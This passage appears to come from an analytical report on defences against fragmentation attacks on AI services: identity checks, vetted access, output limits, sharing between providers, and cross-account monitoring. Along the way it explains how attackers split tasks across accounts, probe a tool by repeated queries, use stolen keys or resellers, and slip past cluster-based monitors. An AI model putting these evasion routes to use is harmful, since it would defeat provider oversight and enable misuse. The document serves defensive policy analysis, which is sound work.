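A provider that can't tell attackers from honest users by their requests can try to learn more about who is asking, or make attacks harder. Sun and colleagues proved that a provider can't determine from its own traffic which users will combine the answers they get, and AI companies have introduced several measures that could add evidence from outside that traffic. Most of what outsiders know about these measures comes from the companies' rules and help pages, which describe requirements in far more detail than results.

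*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one major provider already runs commercially. That rating covers only whether the technology is available. Ansari found that the technology holds up only if the provider cooperates and the user has low or medium ability. A second rater repeated seven of the ratings and gave exactly the same answer for five.

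The law requires little of this. The EU's AI Act and similar rules set thresholds for the computing used to train a model, but according to Ansari, none of them creates obligations about how the model is later used. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. In practice, the rules on identity and access mostly bind customers, because a company can refuse to serve anyone who doesn't meet them.

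### Identity checks and the price of an account

An identity check can hinder a fragmentation attack. If an attacker opens two accounts with the same passport, the service can link them, and a monitor can then read their requests together. Requiring a different person's passport for each new account also makes accounts harder for the attacker to get.

How much the second effect matters depends on the price of an account. In the August 2026 simulations, an attacker who faced no effective defense needed an average of 3.45 accounts per task. If accounts cost $1 each, the attacker would spend $3.45 per task, which would deter nobody. If they cost $500 each, the attacker would spend $1,725, which might deter an amateur but not a government.

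Even a perfect identity check wouldn't reveal which users share answers. In the salary example, two employees using their real identities could still each ask for one average and then compare the answers.

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may have to verify their identity to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. They need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic is introducing these checks for "a few use cases", so an attacker who avoids those uses may never face one. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's 2025 check for customers who connect their own software to its models verified organizations but not individual users.

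The closest thing to a measured effect of ID rules comes from online platforms in general. Researchers at the University of Cambridge track what sellers charge to verify fake accounts by text message on hundreds of sites. Over twelve months, verification for use in the United States and Britain was almost as cheap as in Russia. It was expensive in Japan and Australia, which the researchers attribute to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. This suggests ID rules can raise the price of a fake account, but it doesn't separate their effect from that of SIM costs.

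*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* recommends making disposable identities harder to obtain, because its per-user monitor works only if an attacker keeps the same account. The experiments did not test how much harder these identities would have to be to obtain.

### Vetted access to the strongest models

Anthropic vets organizations before giving them Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted counterpart of the public Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one application program for security teams and another for life scientists.

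Vetting could help against fragmentation by separating honest specialists from the crowd an attacker hides in. If most of the security firms that need a sensitive kind of help moved to vetted accounts, the provider could refuse that help to everyone else while turning away far fewer honest users. In calculations by Sun and colleagues, being able to recognize honest users removed most of the loss from stopping every first attempt. A real program would probably gain less, because some honest users would never apply and others would fail the checks.

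But vetting restricts only the help that the public version, Fable, withholds. Fable answers any piece its classifiers consider harmless, with the same underlying abilities as Mythos. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Honest scientists therefore lose very little by using the public version, but so would an attacker whose pieces resemble ordinary science. The gap is presumably larger on sensitive tasks.

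The two largest programs for security work are Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Daybreak, the current form of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Both reduce safeguards for approved users.

| | Anthropic's program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Access levels | Defense, Red Team, Specialized | Blue, Red |
| Individuals | Defense only, on a paid plan | Yes, on an eligible paid plan |
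| Secure sign-in | Multi-factor authentication, with a stricter form for the Defense level from December 15, 2026 | A physical security key for individuals |
| Strictest conditions | In-depth review with the US government for Specialized access | Separate approval and approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's process for individuals includes a government ID check. Members who don't meet the security requirements can keep using ChatGPT with standard access.

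The sign-in rules are aimed at attackers who take over accounts that someone else has verified, which identity checks don't prevent. Many programs connect to an AI service with an API key, a string of text that works for anyone who copies it. The hacktivist in Anthropic's records ran a whole campaign with stolen keys. Anthropic is therefore ending the use of API keys at the Defense level, and until the December deadline they expire every seven days. OpenAI requires a physical security key whose secret nobody can copy to another device. These rules should make remote theft much harder, but they can't stop verified owners from renting out their accounts and signing in for the renter.

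An approved user could also be an attacker, so monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access, and OpenAI may still block, slow or reroute requests that look risky. Neither company reports in its documentation how many attacks its program has prevented.

### Limits on what leaves the service

An attacker can't combine answers that never leave the service. Suppose the budget planner in the salary example only needs to know whether the department's salaries fit the budget. The personnel assistant could pass the average to a budgeting tool that returns yes or no. Nobody could then subtract one average from another, because the tool wouldn't release the averages.

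But a user who can change the budget figure and ask again will gradually learn the average. Each answer can halve the range of possible values, so 16 answers are enough to find any whole number below 65,536. A system that limits the form of its answers therefore also needs to limit the number of questions or use a monitor that detects this pattern.

Anthropic applies a limit of this kind to vetted security firms that use its models to serve their own customers. In what it calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model, and the customer receives only finished work, such as a report or repaired code, and never writes a prompt or reads the model's raw output. Firms can apply to offer such services now, but Anthropic is not yet reviewing applications for products that customers would operate themselves, even if customers couldn't direct the model.

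Anthropic also puts its own products between users and the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a tool that scans a business customer's code for weaknesses and suggests fixes.

This makes reassembly harder because the attacker, unlike the weak models in the controlled experiments, can't freely choose the next question. The finished work can still be harmful. A report on a system's weaknesses would help someone attack that system, so the rule for managed services also requires that the customer own or operate the code and systems.

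A provider can also limit how much each user can use its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* quotes a framework that includes caps on requests, time-based quotas and identity screening for users who need a lot of output. The reviewers gave the framework 0% for proof that its containment measures, which include access controls, would be sufficient. Caps should work better against people who collect answers in bulk to train another model than against a typical decomposition attack, which may need only seven answers.

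### Warnings between companies

Suppose a firm uses assistants from two AI companies, and an employee asks each assistant for one of the two salary averages. Neither AI company receives both questions, so even a perfect monitor at one of them couldn't detect the attack unless the companies exchanged information.

AI providers share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its member companies signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six participants: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as suspected attackers and their methods, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use it only for safety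 and security.

These categories fit jailbreaks and known attackers much better than fragments. A request for an average salary isn't a weakness in the model or a sign of a threat, so neither company in the example would have a reason to report it. Sharing is more useful once one company has recognized an attacker, as when OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are requests that can serve both harmless and harmful purposes. This project relates more directly to fragmentation, since matched benign requests are dual-use prompts. Members have also exchanged collections of jailbreaks. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements in safety and security, but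 gives no figures.

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they would also share information on Chinese-linked attempts to copy their models. FDD (2026), from a Washington think tank, welcomed the plan but argued that further sharing would need more explicit government oversight. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if voluntary sharing triggers a legal duty to report.

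Attackers can also choose providers that don't take part in sharing. The Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models. But to detect an attack whose pieces all look harmless, providers would have to compare ordinary users' requests across companies, which would raise much greater privacy problems than exchanging a list of jailbreaks.

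### Tests of models in combination

Jones and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety tests should cover combinations of models as well as single models. Little public evidence suggests that developers routinely run such tests before release. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government institutes that test AI models, but describes their work as evaluating that model's cyber capabilities and safeguards.

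*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary. It recommends testing a model during development, after training and as part of a larger system. It also suggests making the task easier for testers who have fewer resources than a real attacker, for example by dividing a complex task into pieces. That comes close to a decomposition attack, but the recommendations on evaluation and red-teaming don't mention pairing the model with another company's model.

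NIST's guidance discusses other models mainly as a baseline. It advises developers to consider which tools attackers already have, including existing models, and to estimate how much risk the new model adds. This is sensible, but a developer who tests each model separately can misjudge that risk. In the code experiment by Jones and colleagues, the safety-trained Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, so it would seem to add no risk, but a weaker open model succeeded far more often with its help.

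### Privacy when a monitor compares many users

A cross-account monitor has to store and compare information from many people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects privacy much more directly than monitoring the training of a model, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology. Partly to protect privacy, NIST recommends running cheap automated scans first and having people check what the scans find.

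Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, looks for patterns across conversations while exposing less user data. A Claude model first summarizes each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. The system groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Analysts read these descriptions instead of the conversations, and Clio drops groups below a minimum size. Anthropic has used it to find a network of accounts that produced search-engine spam, even though no single conversation broke the rules.

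Dropping small groups protects people whose conversations are unusual enough to identify them, but it also makes Clio poor at finding small fragmentation attacks. If four accounts send requests that seem unrelated, the requests will probably end up in different groups, or in one too small for Clio to keep. Before Anthropic can ban anyone, an investigator has to trace a suspicious group back to its accounts, which removes much of the privacy that grouping provided.

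Some businesses don't allow an AI company to keep their data, which conflicts with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. For them, Anthropic plans Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will run automated monitoring on prompts and answers that stay in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is ready, eligible security customers that already have a zero-retention agreement can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. The planned system should protect business secrets better, but linking requests from different customers would require some signal to leave each customer's infrastructure.

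Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the 30-day period matches the one in a White House order on early government access to new models. It concludes that safety monitoring and possible government visibility are now closely related. The match alone is not evidence that officials read the stored conversations, because the order concerns access to models.

Identity checks create another collection of sensitive data. An outside company, Persona, holds the ID images and selfies for Anthropic, whose staff can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data. TechRadar reports that some users still worry about how the companies will store and use it.

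### Honest users who don't get in

Vetting programs may prevent many people from getting an account with the necessary access, and a monitor's false positive rate doesn't count them.

Anthropic considers an organization's work, its legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. It is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Independent researchers can apply only for the Defense level, even if their work requires more. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and doesn't approve anyone under 18. If an applicant fails the identity check, OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it.

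Honest users also lose access because of errors. OpenAI removed some individual members from Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologized and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee approval.

People whom a provider excludes may seek access through an intermediary, as the life scientists on the virology platform did. An intermediary can mix many people's requests under a few accounts, so the provider knows less about who is asking. Stricter vetting could therefore weaken cross-account monitoring if it drives enough honest users to resellers.

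### Models that no provider can monitor

None of these measures applies to a model that an attacker downloads and runs privately. Ansari bases the ratings on commercial services and treats local use as a limit on what they cover. Additional training can remove safeguards built into a model, but controls outside the model, such as a hosting platform's account checks, can still apply to people who use that platform.

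When an attack pairs an open model with a guarded one, a provider can still restrict the guarded model, but those restrictions become less useful as open models catch up. Developers have more influence before they release a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. NIST suggests offering the model through a monitored service first to learn how people use and misuse it, because developers have very few ways to withdraw the weights once they have spread.
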